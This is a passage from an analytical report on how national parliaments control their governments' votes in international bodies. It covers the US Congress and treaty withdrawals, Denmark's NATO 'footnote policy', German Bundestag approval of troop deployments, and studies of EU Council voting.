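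Congress can avoid most of the dispute by putting conditions on funding instead of telling diplomats how to vote. Laws passed in 1990 and 1994 barred American payments to UN agencies that admitted Palestine as a full member. UNESCO, the UN's cultural agency, did so in 2011 over the Obama administration's opposition, and the administration stopped paying, as the laws required. The United States, which had supplied about 22 percent of UNESCO's budget, lost its vote in the agency's general conference in 2013 because of the arrears. The president had complied with Congress, but the funding cut did not change UNESCO's decision and left American diplomats with less influence there.

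### Withdrawals without Congress

On 7 January 2026 Trump ordered the government to withdraw from 66 international bodies. Karsu, in *United States Announces Withdrawal from 66 International Organizations*, traces the list to a review Trump had ordered in 2025 and notes that officials were still examining other bodies.

The law professor Jean Galbraith points out in Verfassungsblog's *Retreating from Internationalism* (2026) that most of the 66 are not treaties or independent organisations. Some are informal groups, and many are offices or programmes within the UN, of which the United States remains a member. Leaving these mostly means no longer attending or paying, although the country still owes its regular UN dues. A president can therefore give up American votes in such a body by sending nobody. The Senate prevented this for amendments to the Chemical Weapons Convention by requiring a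 representative to attend, but few other bodies have such a rule.

The Senate consented to the UN Framework Convention on Climate Change in 1992. A member can leave one year after giving notice. The Constitution sets out how the United States enters a treaty but not how it leaves one. Senator Sheldon Whitehouse called Trump's withdrawal from the convention illegal, arguing that only the Senate can end a treaty it approved, according to Grist's *Trump just took his most dramatic step yet against global climate action*.

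Harold Koh, a former legal adviser to the State Department, has proposed a "mirror image rule" that would support part of this claim. Under this rule, a president would need about as much agreement to leave a treaty as to join it, either from Congress or from two-thirds of the Senate. No court has adopted the rule. Nevitt and Patel find it compelling but think past practice favours the president.

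Courts have avoided the question. In 1979 Senator Barry Goldwater challenged President Carter's decision to end a defence treaty with Taiwan, and the Supreme Court dismissed the case without deciding who was right. In 2002 a lower court dismissed a similar case over the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty. After the January order, the Center for Biological Diversity, an environmental group, said it was considering a lawsuit, according to Free Malaysia Today's *Trump’s withdrawal from bedrock UN climate treaty raises legal questions* (2026).

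Congress would be in a stronger position if it had forbidden the withdrawal in advance. The *Restatement (Fourth)*, an influential summary of American foreign relations law, says that the president may leave a treaty if international law allows it and Congress has not already limited the power. In 2023 Congress barred presidents from leaving NATO without the consent of two-thirds of the Senate or an act of Congress. It has passed no such limit for the climate convention. The 1997 conditions on the Chemical Weapons Convention do not forbid withdrawal either, so a president could leave that convention to escape the duty to vote on amendments.

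Even a clear law might not constrain the president. In 2019 Congress required the president to give it four months' notice before starting to leave the Open Skies Treaty, which let members fly unarmed surveillance aircraft over one another's territory. In 2020 the Trump administration gave the other members notice of withdrawal without waiting four months. The Office of Legal Counsel said the delay interfered with the president's exclusive authority over treaties and diplomacy, although the Supreme Court had declined to recognise so broad a power in 2015.

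In 1948 Congress approved US membership of the World Health Organization by a joint resolution, which reserved the right to leave on one year's notice provided that the United States paid its dues for the organisation's current financial year. Trump gave notice in January 2025, and the United States left after the required year. According to the organisation, it had not paid its dues for 2024 and 2025. The organisation could not force the United States to pay, and Congress did not enforce its condition.

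A later president may be able to reverse the climate withdrawal without a new vote. Galbraith argues that the Senate's 1992 consent is still valid, since nothing in it limits the country to a single period of membership. Others told Grist that leaving cancels the consent, so two-thirds of senators would have to agree again. If Galbraith is right, presidents could leave and rejoin without another Senate vote, and other governments would have to expect another change after each election. Until the country rejoins, it has no vote at the climate convention's annual conference for Congress to control. Nevitt (2026), in *COP31 and the U.S. Retreat from Global Climate Leadership*, expected observers to judge the November 2026 conference mainly by which countries took over the American role.

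## NATO: Danish dissents ordered by parliament and German votes on troops

NATO's members decide by consensus, without voting, so a parliament cannot tell its government how to vote there. A government that disagrees can object, put its disagreement on record or refuse to take part in what the others do. In the 1980s a majority in the Danish parliament made ministers put its objections to NATO's nuclear policy on record. In Germany, the government needs the Bundestag's approval to send armed soldiers abroad, so the Bundestag can stop them from taking part in a NATO operation there.

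### How NATO decides without voting

NATO adopts a decision if no member objects. According to FOI (2024), the Swedish defence research agency, this consensus rule grew out of practice and is not in the North Atlantic Treaty of 1949. NATO applies it at every level, from the North Atlantic Council, where all members sit, down to the lowest committee (NATO, 2023).

NATO members often take decisions under a "silence procedure", in which officials circulate a text with a deadline and it passes unless a member objects in time. *To Protect the Pledge*, an article in Columbia University's *Journal of International Affairs*, points out that a member can therefore let a decision through without ever saying yes. A parliament that wants to stop the decision has to get its government to object before a deadline that the parliament may not know about.

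In theory every member has a veto, but a government that uses it alone comes under heavy pressure. In early 2003 the United States wanted NATO to plan the defence of Turkey in case of war in neighbouring Iraq. France, Germany and Belgium objected because they thought planning would make the war look inevitable. The other members moved the question to the Defence Planning Committee, in which France did not take part. According to the Congressional Research Service (2003), Belgium was by then isolated and dropped its objection. NATO then sent radar aircraft and air-defence missiles to Turkey.

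In March 2003 Senator Carl Levin asked the American administration to raise with the allies the reform of NATO's decision-making. The alliance kept its consensus rule, and NATO's *The consultation process and Article 4* (2025) still describes consensus as the basis of every decision.

A government that doesn't want to block its allies can have its dissent printed in a footnote to the communiqué, the public statement that ministers issue after a meeting. It can also agree to an operation but send no troops. Because NATO has few forces of its own, withholding troops can do more harm than a footnote.

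### The Danish footnotes

In September 1982 the Conservative Poul Schlüter formed a four-party minority government. The Social Liberals supported his economic policy, but on security they voted with the Social Democrats and two parties further to the left. Together these four opposition parties had a majority in the Folketing, which can end a debate by adopting a motion that tells the government what to do. Such a motion is not a law, but a government that ignores one risks a vote of no confidence, as it does if it ignores an EU mandate.

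Aarhus University's *Foreign policy* counts 23 motions on security between 1982 and 1988. In *Den brede enigheds ophør*, the historian Rasmus Mariager puts the number at just under 30, of which six were so conventional that a broad majority supported them. The governing parties voted against only eight and abstained on about half. They often had reason not to oppose the Social Democrats' motions, which were usually milder than those of the Socialist People's Party and kept the stronger ones from passing.

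One early motion concerned Denmark's payments for missile infrastructure. In December 1979 NATO decided to station 572 nuclear missiles in western Europe unless it reached an agreement with the Soviet Union by the end of 1983. The Social Democrats, then in office, supported the decision. Denmark would not host any missiles, but all members were to help pay for the infrastructure. Soon after losing power, the Social Democrats proposed suspending the Danish payments, arguing that NATO had not yet tried everything to reach an agreement. The Folketing adopted the proposal. Members could easily check whether the government had stopped paying.

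In another motion, in May 1983, the Folketing told the government to seek more time for the negotiations and to oppose stationing missiles while the talks continued. Danish ministers could not persuade the larger allies, so they dissented in footnotes to NATO statements that backed the missiles. This let the allies publish their statements and showed the Folketing that Denmark had objected. Both opponents and supporters came to call this the "footnote policy".

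The missiles began to arrive in Britain and West Germany in November 1983. Denmark had already consented to them in 1979, so NATO did not need a new decision that Danish ministers could have blocked. The Social Democrats also wanted Denmark to stay in NATO and generally asked for reservations, not vetoes. A footnote therefore had about as much effect as a small country's vote against a measure that already has a majority in the EU's Council, although NATO's consensus rule gave Denmark more power than such a country has.

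It is harder to say how much the footnotes damaged Denmark's standing. Nikolaj Petersen, a scholar of Danish foreign policy, concludes in *'Footnoting' as a political instrument* that they caused quarrels at home, drew criticism from allies and moved Denmark away from NATO's mainstream. But Mariager notes that Denmark became steadily more integrated into NATO's defence policy in the same years, with the Social Democrats' support. Greece also entered reservations, and Norway's Labour government followed in 1986.

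According to Petersen, Schlüter's government accepted the footnotes to stay in power. Foreign Minister Uffe Ellemann-Jensen thus had to present positions that he publicly opposed. The majority could make him register a dissent but not argue for it well, and the allies knew that he disagreed with it.

### The warship resolution and the 1988 election

For about thirty years Denmark had refused to accept nuclear weapons on its territory in peacetime. The United States would neither confirm nor deny that a particular ship carried them. The two policies could coexist as long as nobody pressed for an answer about visiting ships, but by 1988 retired American naval officers were saying that ships routinely took nuclear weapons into foreign ports.

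On 14 April 1988 the Folketing instructed the government to tell visiting warships about the Danish ban. Hans M. Kristensen, in *The 1988 National Election*, stresses that captains did not have to reply or reveal what their ships carried. Schlüter nevertheless warned that the resolution could weaken NATO's ability to protect Denmark, and promised to report on its effects within ten days.

The next morning George Shultz, the American Secretary of State, issued a statement at the Danish government's request, saying his government was "deeply distressed". He warned of serious consequences only if Denmark implemented the resolution in a way that conflicted with American policy. Unnamed NATO sources told the newspaper *Berlingske Tidende* that the alliance could live with the text.

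On 19 April, before the ten days were up, Schlüter called an election for 10 May. During the campaign NATO moved a meeting on nuclear planning from Kolding, in Denmark, to Brussels, and Britain and France postponed naval visits. The American ambassador reported to Washington that these changes had kept NATO on the front pages.

In Putnam's model, a government can use its parliament's demands to get a better deal from foreign governments. Schlüter did the reverse, using the allies' objections against a majority in his own parliament. He warned voters of a danger to the alliance, and his government had invited the allies to describe some of that danger.

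Neither side clearly won the election, but the Social Liberals joined Schlüter's new government, which broke up the majority behind the footnotes. On 7 June the foreign ministry sent all embassies in Copenhagen a note repeating the ban on nuclear weapons, in which it also promised to respect the allies' policy of not disclosing them. The ministry added a sentence to its port clearances saying Denmark assumed the visit would comply with Danish rules, without mentioning nuclear weapons.

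The government had therefore done much of what the resolution asked, though it wrote to embassies instead of ships' captains. The United States accepted the arrangement and in July sent a destroyer that could carry nuclear weapons to the port of Aalborg. Kristensen thinks that American ships kept violating the ban. The issue largely disappeared in 1991, when President George H. W. Bush decided to remove nuclear weapons from surface ships.

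The Danish parties also began to cooperate again. In November 1988 they all jointly requested a debate on foreign policy, according to Folketinget's *Beretning over Forslag til folketingsbeslutning om en aktiv dansk freds- og afspændingspolitik* (1989), and a Social Democrat was the first to sign the motion that passed.

### Disloyalty or democratic control?

According to Mariager's *„Ostpolitikkens anden fase“*, critics of the footnotes argued that the constitution gives the government responsibility for foreign policy, that allies lost confidence in Denmark, and that a country could not reject NATO's nuclear strategy and remain a full member. Many also thought the Social Democrats wanted to embarrass Schlüter or please the left.

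Their view later became influential. Anders Fogh Rasmussen, prime minister from 2001, often cited the footnotes as disloyalty that Denmark must never repeat, and he took the country into the Iraq War in 2003 to stand by the United States. Aarhus University calls the comparison between the footnotes and Iraq contrived, partly because most NATO members did not send combat troops there.

The Social Democrats replied that they had developed their policy with sister parties in Norway, the Low Countries and West Germany, many of which also wanted to revive détente. Mariager thinks this cooperation, and especially the West German party's ideas, influenced them. *Forspil til fodnoter. Socialdemokratiets udenrigs- og sikkerhedspolitik 1979-82* adds that Social Democratic ministers were already divided over relations with Washington while they were in government, so the policy was more than a trick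 to weaken Schlüter. But the party changed its position on the missile payments soon after losing office, and Mariager accepts that its critics were partly right.

The critics' constitutional charge is the weakest, because a Danish government that cannot accept the parliamentary majority's foreign policy may resign or call an election over it. Schlüter did neither until April 1988. Their complaint about responsibility is stronger, because the opposition parties decided what Denmark would say about nuclear weapons without having to negotiate with the allies or take office.

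### The confidential committee

The Danish government usually consults parliament in closed meetings of the Foreign Policy Committee. The constitution obliges ministers to consult the committee on matters of major importance, such as taking part in a military operation. Members receive memoranda and embassy reports, according to the Danish Parliament's *The Foreign Policy Committee*, but must keep what they learn confidential.

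The committee does not issue mandates like those Danish ministers need for EU laws. Its secrecy lets a minister speak openly about what allies want and which operations they are planning, but it also prevents a member who hears something alarming from telling the public. The footnote majority could give orders because it voted in open session, where everyone could see if a minister disobeyed.

### Three rulings on German soldiers

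Until the 1990s West German soldiers had mostly stayed within NATO's territory, and lawyers disagreed about whether the constitution allowed them to fight elsewhere. In 1993 German crews helped NATO enforce a no-fly zone over Bosnia. They flew in AWACS planes, which use radar to watch the airspace and guide other aircraft. The Social Democrats took the matter to the Federal Constitutional Court, and so did the Free Democrats, even though they were part of the government.

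On 12 July 1994 the Court ruled that Germany could join such operations, but that the Bundestag had to consent to each armed deployment, in principle beforehand. The judges inferred this requirement from the constitution's rules on the military and from German constitutional tradition, since no article states it directly. Germans have since called the Bundeswehr, their armed forces, a "parliamentary army", a term that also appears in the Bundestag's *The influence of the Defence Committee on international missions of the Bundeswehr*.

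The next case tested whether the Bundestag also had to approve changes in what NATO does. In April 1999 NATO's leaders adopted a new Strategic Concept, which made crisis operations outside the members' territory one of the alliance's tasks. The left-wing PDS group in the Bundestag argued that this amounted to a new treaty and needed a law. The Court disagreed in November 2001, holding that governments may develop a treaty without parliament's consent as long as they stay within the programme that parliament approved.

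The ruling let governments greatly widen NATO's role by consensus. The Bundestag could accept this more easily because no German soldier could take part in a new kind of mission without its consent. The Bundestag's *Final Report by the Commission* (2015), from a commission led by former defence minister Volker Rühe, describes this requirement as a safeguard against such changes in the alliance.

The third case came out of the dispute over Turkey. German crews were aboard the AWACS planes NATO sent there in 2003, and the government did not ask the Bundestag for approval, arguing that the crews were only watching Turkish airspace. The Free Democrats, now in opposition, sued. The Court refused to intervene during the war in Iraq, although it thought the government might well have violated the Bundestag's rights.

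The Federal Constitutional Court's *Judgment of the Second Senate of 7 May 2008* (2008) found that the government had violated the Bundestag's rights. The Bundestag must approve a deployment if there is a "concrete expectation" that German soldiers will be involved in armed conflict, and judges can fully review the government's assessment. Soldiers can be involved without firing a weapon, since a radar crew on the edge of a war can find targets for others to shoot at.

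The ruling closed a loophole for later missions, but it came five years after the flights ended. As in the CETA cases, the judges were much more willing to enforce parliament's rights once the allies were no longer waiting for Germany.

### The 2005 Act

Germany wrote these principles into a statute in March 2005. Section 1 of the *Parlamentsbeteiligungsgesetz* (2005), the Parliamentary Participation Act, requires the Bundestag's approval for every deployment of armed German forces abroad. Planning does not count as a deployment, nor does humanitarian aid in which soldiers carry weapons only for self-defence and are not expected to be drawn into fighting.

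The government's request must state the mission's purpose, area, legal basis, expected duration and cost, and the maximum number of soldiers. The Bundestag can accept or reject the request but cannot amend it. Members who want different limits must either persuade the government before it submits the request or threaten to vote no.

| Situation | Procedure | If the Bundestag does nothing |
|---|---|---|
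| Ordinary deployment | The Bundestag votes beforehand | The soldiers stay at home |
| Small deployment, or an unchanged extension | Members may demand a debate within seven days | The deployment goes ahead |
| Emergency, or a rescue that publicity would endanger | The government acts, then asks for approval without delay | The deployment continues for the time being, but must end if the Bundestag votes no |
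| Recall | The Bundestag votes to revoke its approval | The deployment continues until its mandate expires |

The simplified procedure in the second row is meant for cases such as individual soldiers serving in a UN mission, an example listed in the *Parlamentsbeteiligungsgesetz* as published in the Bundesgesetzblatt in 2005. A parliamentary group or 5 percent of members can stop the procedure by asking for a debate. By mid-2015 only four mandates had passed this way, all extensions.

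The Rühe Commission blamed this partly on the rule that silence counts as approval. The PDS had announced that it would demand a debate on every request because it did not want to appear to consent. In its Lisbon judgment, the Constitutional Court had also refused to treat silence as approval. The Commission found that the simplified procedure saved little time except when the Bundestag was not sitting.

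The emergency rule saves much more time, but approval afterwards may have little effect. German soldiers landed in Kabul on 16 August 2021 to evacuate people fleeing the Taliban. The Bundestag approved the mission on 25 August, and the last German evacuation flight left the next day. In 2015 the Constitutional Court ruled on a rescue flight to Libya that was over before the Bundestag could vote. It held that the government did not need approval for a mission that had already ended, but did have to inform parliament about it. Parliament can recall soldiers from a long mission, but it cannot undo a short one. Some decisions about AI might be just as hard to reverse.

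The right to recall troops lets the Bundestag react if a mission changes, but a recall needs a majority, and the majority usually supports the government. The Bundestag gets a more regular chance to end a mission when the mandate expires, normally after a year at most, because the government then has to ask for approval again.

### What 138 approvals show

Between the 1994 ruling and May 2015, the government made 138 requests and the Bundestag approved every one. The Rühe Commission took this as evidence that Germany was reliable, though a sceptic could conclude that the Bundestag approves whatever the government wants.

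The German votes seem to have mattered more than the count of approvals suggests. In November 2001 Chancellor Gerhard Schröder lacked a majority within his own coalition for sending soldiers to the American-led fight against terrorism, so he tied the question to a vote of confidence. He won with 336 votes, two more than he needed. The government also told the Commission that it had dropped a few small missions because a full parliamentary procedure seemed like too much effort. Some of these were short-notice UN requests, which never appeared in the count.

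Wagner (2017), in *The Bundestag as a Champion of Parliamentary Control of Military Missions*, found that the radical left consistently opposed military deployments and that support grew towards the right, with the Christian Democrats most in favour. Although the opposition lost, it could make its case in public each time.

The approval process has been fast enough for most purposes. The Bundestag debated 96 requests under the 2005 Act and decided 93 of them within two sitting weeks, including 21 within one. The government often took longer to write a mandate than members took to approve it. The government can also submit a request before the North Atlantic Council decides, as it did for the Resolute Support training mission in Afghanistan.

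### When one country's crew is part of everyone's plane

If Germany refuses to send an infantry battalion, another ally can send one, but replacing Germans inside a shared unit is much harder. In 2015 Germany supplied about a third of the personnel for NATO's AWACS fleet at Geilenkirchen, including specialised aircrew who take a long time to train. The planes could have flown without them at first, but not for a long operation.

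The Rühe Commission called such units "composite capabilities". Germans also filled about 15 percent of the posts in NATO's command structure, and a few countries supplied all of NATO's Patriot air-defence missiles. Allies share such forces to save money, but a country that gives up its own equipment needs to know that the others will take part. Unlike a Danish footnote, which left the rest of the alliance free to act, a German refusal can make it harder for the others to carry out their decisions.

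The problem became obvious in 2011. At the start of the year Germany did not join NATO's AWACS flights over Afghanistan. In March it abstained when the UN Security Council authorised force in Libya. It then withdrew its crews from the AWACS planes used in NATO's operation there, but did not block the operation in NATO. To relieve the allies, it later let crews fly over Afghanistan instead, with the Bundestag's approval.

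The German government decided to stay out of both operations, and the Bundestag had not refused anything. Under German law, the Bundestag cannot send soldiers unless the government asks, so German crews would not have flown over Libya even if parliamentary approval had been abolished. Many allies nevertheless concluded that they could not rely on a country whose parliament had to approve each mission.

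The Bundestag also has less freedom as forces become more integrated. Members can still legally vote no, but they know that a refusal would now damage an operation that other countries want. Ekkehard Brose described this conflict in *When Germany Sends Troops Abroad* (2013), written for the Berlin research institute SWP, and argued that Germany had to reconcile democratic accountability with solidarity towards its allies.

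### The Rühe Commission's proposals

The Bundestag set up the Rühe Commission in March 2014 to find out how to protect parliament's rights as allied forces became more integrated. It was supposed to have 16 members, but the Greens and the Left refused to appoint any, so the governing parties' 12 appointees did the work alone.

The Commission wanted the government to report every year on the shared forces Germany had promised to support, and to tell the Bundestag early when a new one was being planned. Its members could then object while there was still time to keep some spare capacity or make a unit less dependent on Germans. The Bundestag would still vote on each armed deployment. The Commission did not propose a legal promise to the allies that Germany would always take part, and it knew of no NATO or EU country willing to make one.

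Other proposals would have reduced the number of votes. Germans working in NATO or EU headquarters would not have needed approval unless they entered a conflict area or operated weapons used there. The law would also have presumed that certain medical, logistics, training and observer missions were unlikely to involve fighting. To make the simplified procedure more acceptable, the proposals would have let a party agree to skip the debate while recording its opposition to the mission.

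The presumption about training missions was the most open to objection, because trainers in a country at war may come under attack and the government would have been the first to judge how likely that was. *Für eine Stärkung des Parlamentsbeteiligungsgesetzes*, by a commission at the Hamburg peace research institute IFSH, called instead for a stronger Act and cited the protection that the Lisbon judgment gives to the Bundestag's approval of deployments.

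The governing parties introduced a bill based on the Rühe report in January 2016, but it lapsed because the Bundestag did not pass it before the 2017 election. The 2005 Act does not appear to have changed since, including in 2025 and 2026.

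## What decided whether parliamentary control worked

A parliament may get the vote it wants from its government without getting the decision it wants from the international body. Austria's ministers voted against the Mercosur agreement, as parliament had instructed, but were outvoted. The US Congress told American directors at the World Bank to oppose certain loans. Most of those loans were approved anyway, but Congress did change some of the Bank's rules.

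### The cases compared

| Case | Device | Binding? | If parliament does nothing | Who enforces it | Voting rule in the body | Time taken | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germany: EU bank's lending cap, 2024 | Approval by law | Yes | Germany votes no | Constitutional Court | Unanimity | Under a year | Approved |
| Germany: loan to Greece, 2015 | Approval by resolution | Yes | Germany votes no | Constitutional Court | No member against | 8 days from final terms | Approved as negotiated |
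| Germany: CETA, 2016 | Court conditions on a yes vote | Yes | Conditions still apply | Constitutional Court | In practice, Germany had to agree | 15 days | Safeguards, some weaker than ordered |
| Germany: soldiers abroad, 1994–2015 | Approval by resolution | Yes | Soldiers stay at home | Constitutional Court | Consensus in NATO | Usually two sitting weeks at most | All 138 requests approved |
| Denmark: EU laws | Committee mandate | Politically | Minister gets the mandate | Threat of a no-confidence vote | Usually qualified majority | 13 months for the AI Act | Refusals almost unknown |
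| Denmark: NATO missiles, 1982–88 | Resolutions | Politically | Government decides | Threat of a no-confidence vote | Consensus | Six years | Dissents on record; missiles arrived |
| Austria: Mercosur, 2019–26 | Committee instruction | Yes, with exceptions | Minister decides | Parliament | Qualified majority | Over six years | Minister obeyed; Austria lost |
| Austria: nature law, 2024 | Opinion of the provinces | Disputed | Minister decides | Nobody, in practice | Qualified majority | 13 months from last opinion | Minister voted yes; law passed |
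| US: IMF reforms of 2010 | Approval by law | Yes | No American consent | Congress, through funding | 85 percent of votes | Five years | Delay, then approval with a concession |
| US: World Bank loans | Standing instructions | Yes, though presidents object | Treasury decides | Congress, through funding | Simple majority | Decades | Most loans passed; some rules changed |
| US: chemical weapons amendments | Treaty condition | Yes | President must still vote yes or no | Senate, with difficulty | Majority, and no member against | None so far | Untested |

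Four explanations seem plausible: the country's vote was pivotal, silence counted as a no, parliament got information early, or the government lacked a safe majority at home. Each fits some of these cases but not others.

### A pivotal vote

Whether a country could block a decision on its own helps to explain whether its parliament changed that decision. The IMF reforms needed the approval of the United States, and CETA needed Germany's. Both countries won concessions. Austria could not stop the Mercosur agreement on its own.

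The World Bank is the clearest counterexample. American directors had far too few votes to block loans, but Congress had leverage because the Bank needed its money. Denmark is another counterexample. It could in theory have blocked NATO statements in the 1980s, but its parliament settled for having Denmark's objections recorded in footnotes.

Ministers can also be less willing to obey parliament when their vote would decide the outcome. Leonore Gewessler could save the nature law by voting yes, whereas Austrian ministers could oppose the Mercosur agreement with little consequence because it would pass anyway. Ministers who disagree with parliament's order therefore have the most to gain by ignoring it in the votes where it matters most.

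### A default of no

It is hard to separate the effect of the default from that of a pivotal vote. In every case where parliament's silence counted as a no, the country could also block the decision or withhold soldiers that only it could send. One reason is that legislators chose this default for decisions their country could block.

The default forces a government to come to parliament more reliably than the Danish and Austrian rules do, but it does not make parliament refuse. The Bundestag approved the Greek loan and every troop deployment. Ministers can also obey parliament without such a rule, as Austrian ministers did when they followed the Mercosur instruction and Danish ministers did when they recorded dissents.

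### Early information

Early information seems to help most when members want to change details. The 120-day rule gave environmental groups time to study World Bank projects, and the Danish mandate on traineeships set out a test for a text still under negotiation.

Timing matters less when a parliament only has to refuse. The Obama administration asked Congress to approve the IMF reforms more than two years after the governors had agreed on them, and Congress still got a concession. Acting early also does not guarantee success. Austria's parliament issued its Mercosur instruction more than six years before the vote, and Austria still lost. Members can also leave information unused. The Danish committee had its first memorandum on the AI Act within ten weeks of the proposal but did not deal with the mandate until almost a year later.

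### A government without a safe majority

Parliaments give more orders to weak governments. The Danish footnotes came from an opposition majority, Austria's parliament issued its Mercosur instruction while a caretaker cabinet was in office, and a Republican House held up IMF reforms that a Democratic president wanted.

A weak government makes it easier for parliament to issue an order, but it does not guarantee control. Olaf Scholz's government had lost its majority and still got the EU bank's lending cap through. Control has also worked when the government's party or coalition had a majority. Congress won the World Bank's Inspection Panel in 1993, when Democrats held the presidency and both chambers, and the Austrian government obeyed the Mercosur instruction in 2026 although its majority could have tried to withdraw it. Laws, courts and budgets can keep an order effective after the government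 has recovered.

These cases are well known because they were important or disputed, so they are a poor guide to ordinary votes. Political scientists have studied ordinary votes by comparing countries across thousands of decisions in the EU's Council.

### Measuring the strength of parliaments

The most widely used measure comes from Thomas Winzen, who published it in 2012 and later extended the data to 2020. It covers five features (Winzen 2021, *The institutional position of national parliaments in the European Union*). Three concern information: whether parliament has a committee for EU affairs, whether its specialised committees take part, and whether the government must send memoranda on EU documents. The other two concern constraint: whether parliament can impose a scrutiny reservation and whether it can issue a mandate. Each feature scores between 0 and 1. The newer version averages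 the information and constraint scores separately, then averages the two results.

A parliament scores 0.83 for information and 0.5 for constraint, or 0.67 overall, if it has an EU committee (1), optional involvement of specialised committees (0.5), compulsory memoranda (1), no scrutiny reservation (0) and binding mandates (1). The index does not record whether a minister may go ahead when parliament is silent, so parliaments with opposite rules on this can get the same score.

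Auel, Rozenberg and Tacea published a rival index in 2015, drawing on a project that also recorded how active parliaments were. They argue that formal strength alone is a poor guide to what members do, though strong rights make activity easier. The choice of index affects which parliaments rank highest. Denmark, Finland, Lithuania and Slovakia lead Winzen's index, while Germany and Finland lead the 2015 index.

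Parliaments have gained power over time. Winzen found that by 2019, about half of the euro countries' parliaments had noteworthy formal rights over decisions in the euro rescue fund. Large differences remained, and some parliaments had little more than a basic committee structure.

Pahre (1997), in *Endogenous Domestic Institutions in Two-Level Games and Parliamentary Oversight*, traced such differences to party politics. In his model, parties can constrain a government by joining its coalition or by setting up effective oversight, and his main example is Denmark. Of the EU's newest members at the time, he thought Sweden most likely to develop a Danish-style system and Austria least likely. Sweden did develop one, but Austria's constitution gives its parliament more binding powers than Sweden's parliament has. He could reply that Austria's parliament seldom uses them.

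Governing parties also have reasons to want oversight. Using data on 22 countries from 1984 to 2006, Winzen (2013) found that these parties' members of parliament created it to gain a say in policy as European integration became more important. They also improved their access to information when the governing parties were divided over Europe. This is further evidence against the idea that only weak governments face control.

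### Do governments with strong parliaments vote no more often?

Governments rarely oppose legislation openly in the Council. *Signals to their parliaments?* (Hagemann, Bailer and Herzog, 2019) covers 1,722 legislative acts from 2004 to 2016. At least one government voted no on 13 percent of them, and at least one voted no or abstained on 23 percent.

An analysis of 27,737 votes by individual governments up to 2014 controlled for factors such as public support for the EU and the size of the economy. The probability that a government would vote no or abstain was more than twice as high with the strongest parliament, in Denmark, as with the weakest, in Belgium and Luxembourg, though it was still low. It was three times as high where many parties in parliament shared the bargaining power as where a few held it.

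Hagemann and colleagues interpret these votes as signals to parliaments at home, since a government that opposes a proposal at the final stage seldom expects to stop it. Governments can also attach written statements to their votes, and governments with strong parliaments attached more negative statements, but not more neutral or positive ones. Like the Danish footnotes in NATO, a negative statement with a yes vote records disagreement but lets the decision pass.

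In *National parliamentary control and voting in the Council of the European Union*, Van Gruisen and Crombez (2019) studied 1,387 proposals between 2004 and 2014 and found, in contrast, that strong parliaments affect how governments object more than how often. They start with a game in which a government dislikes a proposal that will pass anyway. If the government abstains or only attaches a negative statement, it gains goodwill abroad worth *b*, but parliament may punish it for being too soft. Punishment reduces parliament's payoff by *c*, a number between 0 and 1, and the government's by 1 − *c*, so a well-equipped parliament loses little by punishing while the government loses a lot. Voters reward parliament with *m* for punishing the government.

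The government votes no if parliament would punish it for not doing so (*c* < *m*) and the punishment would outweigh the goodwill (1 − *c* > *b*). Suppose *b* is 0.4 and *m* is 0.5. A strong parliament (*c* = 0.3) would punish the government, which would lose 0.7, so the government votes no. A weak parliament (*c* = 0.7) does nothing, and the government abstains or writes a statement.

To test this, they combined Winzen's index with a measure of Euroscepticism, based on public distrust of the EU and the share of seats held by Eurosceptic parties. They treated Euroscepticism as a sign that members of parliament wanted to use their powers. In countries that had joined before 2004 and had strong parliaments, a rise in Euroscepticism from 0.1 to 0.8 on a scale of 0 to 1 raised the chance that a dissenting government would vote no from 15 to almost 90 percent. It had no such effect in the older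 member states with weak parliaments. The combination of strong parliaments and Euroscepticism had no significant effect in the newer member states, perhaps because those governments were keener to seem cooperative.

The two studies conflict less than they seem to. Hagemann and colleagues compared countries with one another, so unmeasured differences between, say, Denmark and Belgium may explain part of their result. Van Gruisen and Crombez compared each country with itself over time, which removes such differences. But parliaments' formal powers hardly changed in those years, so this method can only show what happens when members of a strong parliament become more Eurosceptic, not whether countries with strong parliaments dissent more.

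Public opinion is a rival explanation. *Government responsiveness in the European Union* (Hagemann, Hobolt and Wratil, 2017) examined Council decisions since 1999 and found that governments were more likely to oppose extensions of EU authority when their voters were sceptical of the EU. A minister may therefore vote no to please the public, whether or not parliament has strong powers. EUmatrix's *EU Council* (2026) analysed votes from 2009 to 2025 and found a trend towards fewer unanimous decisions, with a small group of governments responsible for much of the dissent. It did not test whether parliaments were the cause.

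The game also assumes that parliament and government want the same policy, which leaves out the cases where control matters most. In one such case, the Dutch justice minister Ard van der Steur had helped to negotiate a plan for an EU prosecutors' office, but opposed it in June 2016 after the Dutch parliament had voted against the idea.

Few of these votes could have changed a decision. Van Gruisen and Crombez counted 514 proposals on which at least one government dissented. The result would have been different on only eight of them if a government that attached a negative statement had instead voted no or abstained. One was a 2011 directive on road charges for lorries, which either Britain or Sweden could have blocked.

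### Does a strong parliament help a government bargain?

Schneider, Finke and Bailer (2010), in *Bargaining power in the European Union*, compared how well different models predicted 66 EU decisions. They found that domestic constraints were not a particularly important source of bargaining power, although in theory a government should get better deals when its parliament limits what it can accept. The best model included how much each government cared about the issue.

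A domestic constraint may help negotiators only if they mention it. Johansson (2015), in *Negotiations as Usual*, used a survey of 249 officials who negotiate in 11 of the Council's preparatory bodies. The officials named the colleagues who most often cited political constraints at home and those who had the most influence. Their answers gave each country two scores in each body, its share of the points for constraints and its share of the points for influence, for a total of 297 pairs.

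Countries that cited constraints more often had more influence, even after controlling for the size of their economies. Each extra percentage point on the constraint score was associated with 0.14 more points of influence. At most this added about 4.5 points, roughly the estimated gap between Austria and Germany due to their size. The effect was 0.10 in bodies that decide by qualified majority and 0.27 in those that need unanimity, as one would expect if constraints help a government most when it has a veto. However, only three of the bodies needed unanimity, and two of those dealt with security.

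Other results contradict the theory. Johansson found no effect for minority governments or for majority governments with the strongest parliaments, although these governments' constraints should be the most believable. He suggests that a minority government can look for another majority at home, so its partners may doubt that it is constrained. The result for minority governments also changes if caretaker governments are counted among them. He found no effect for countries with economies smaller than Finland's either. And his data measure reputation, so officials may just pay more attention when an influential colleague complains about parliament.

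The evidence from treaty negotiations is more favourable, since parliaments have to ratify the result. Hug and Koenig (2002) found that taking ratification into account helped to explain the content of the EU's Amsterdam Treaty. According to earlier work cited by Koenig and Slapin (2004), a sceptical legislature can help a government that wants more cooperation, but if the two are too far apart, the deal moves towards what the legislature wants.

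### Powers that parliaments seldom use

One objection is that most of these powers exist mainly on paper. *Der Europaausschuss des dänischen Folketing* (Mickler 2011) examined 1,029 mandates that Danish ministers requested between 2000 and 2009. Ministers almost never faced a majority against them, although every government in that period was a minority government. The Bundestag's 138 approvals of troop deployments seem to follow a similar pattern.

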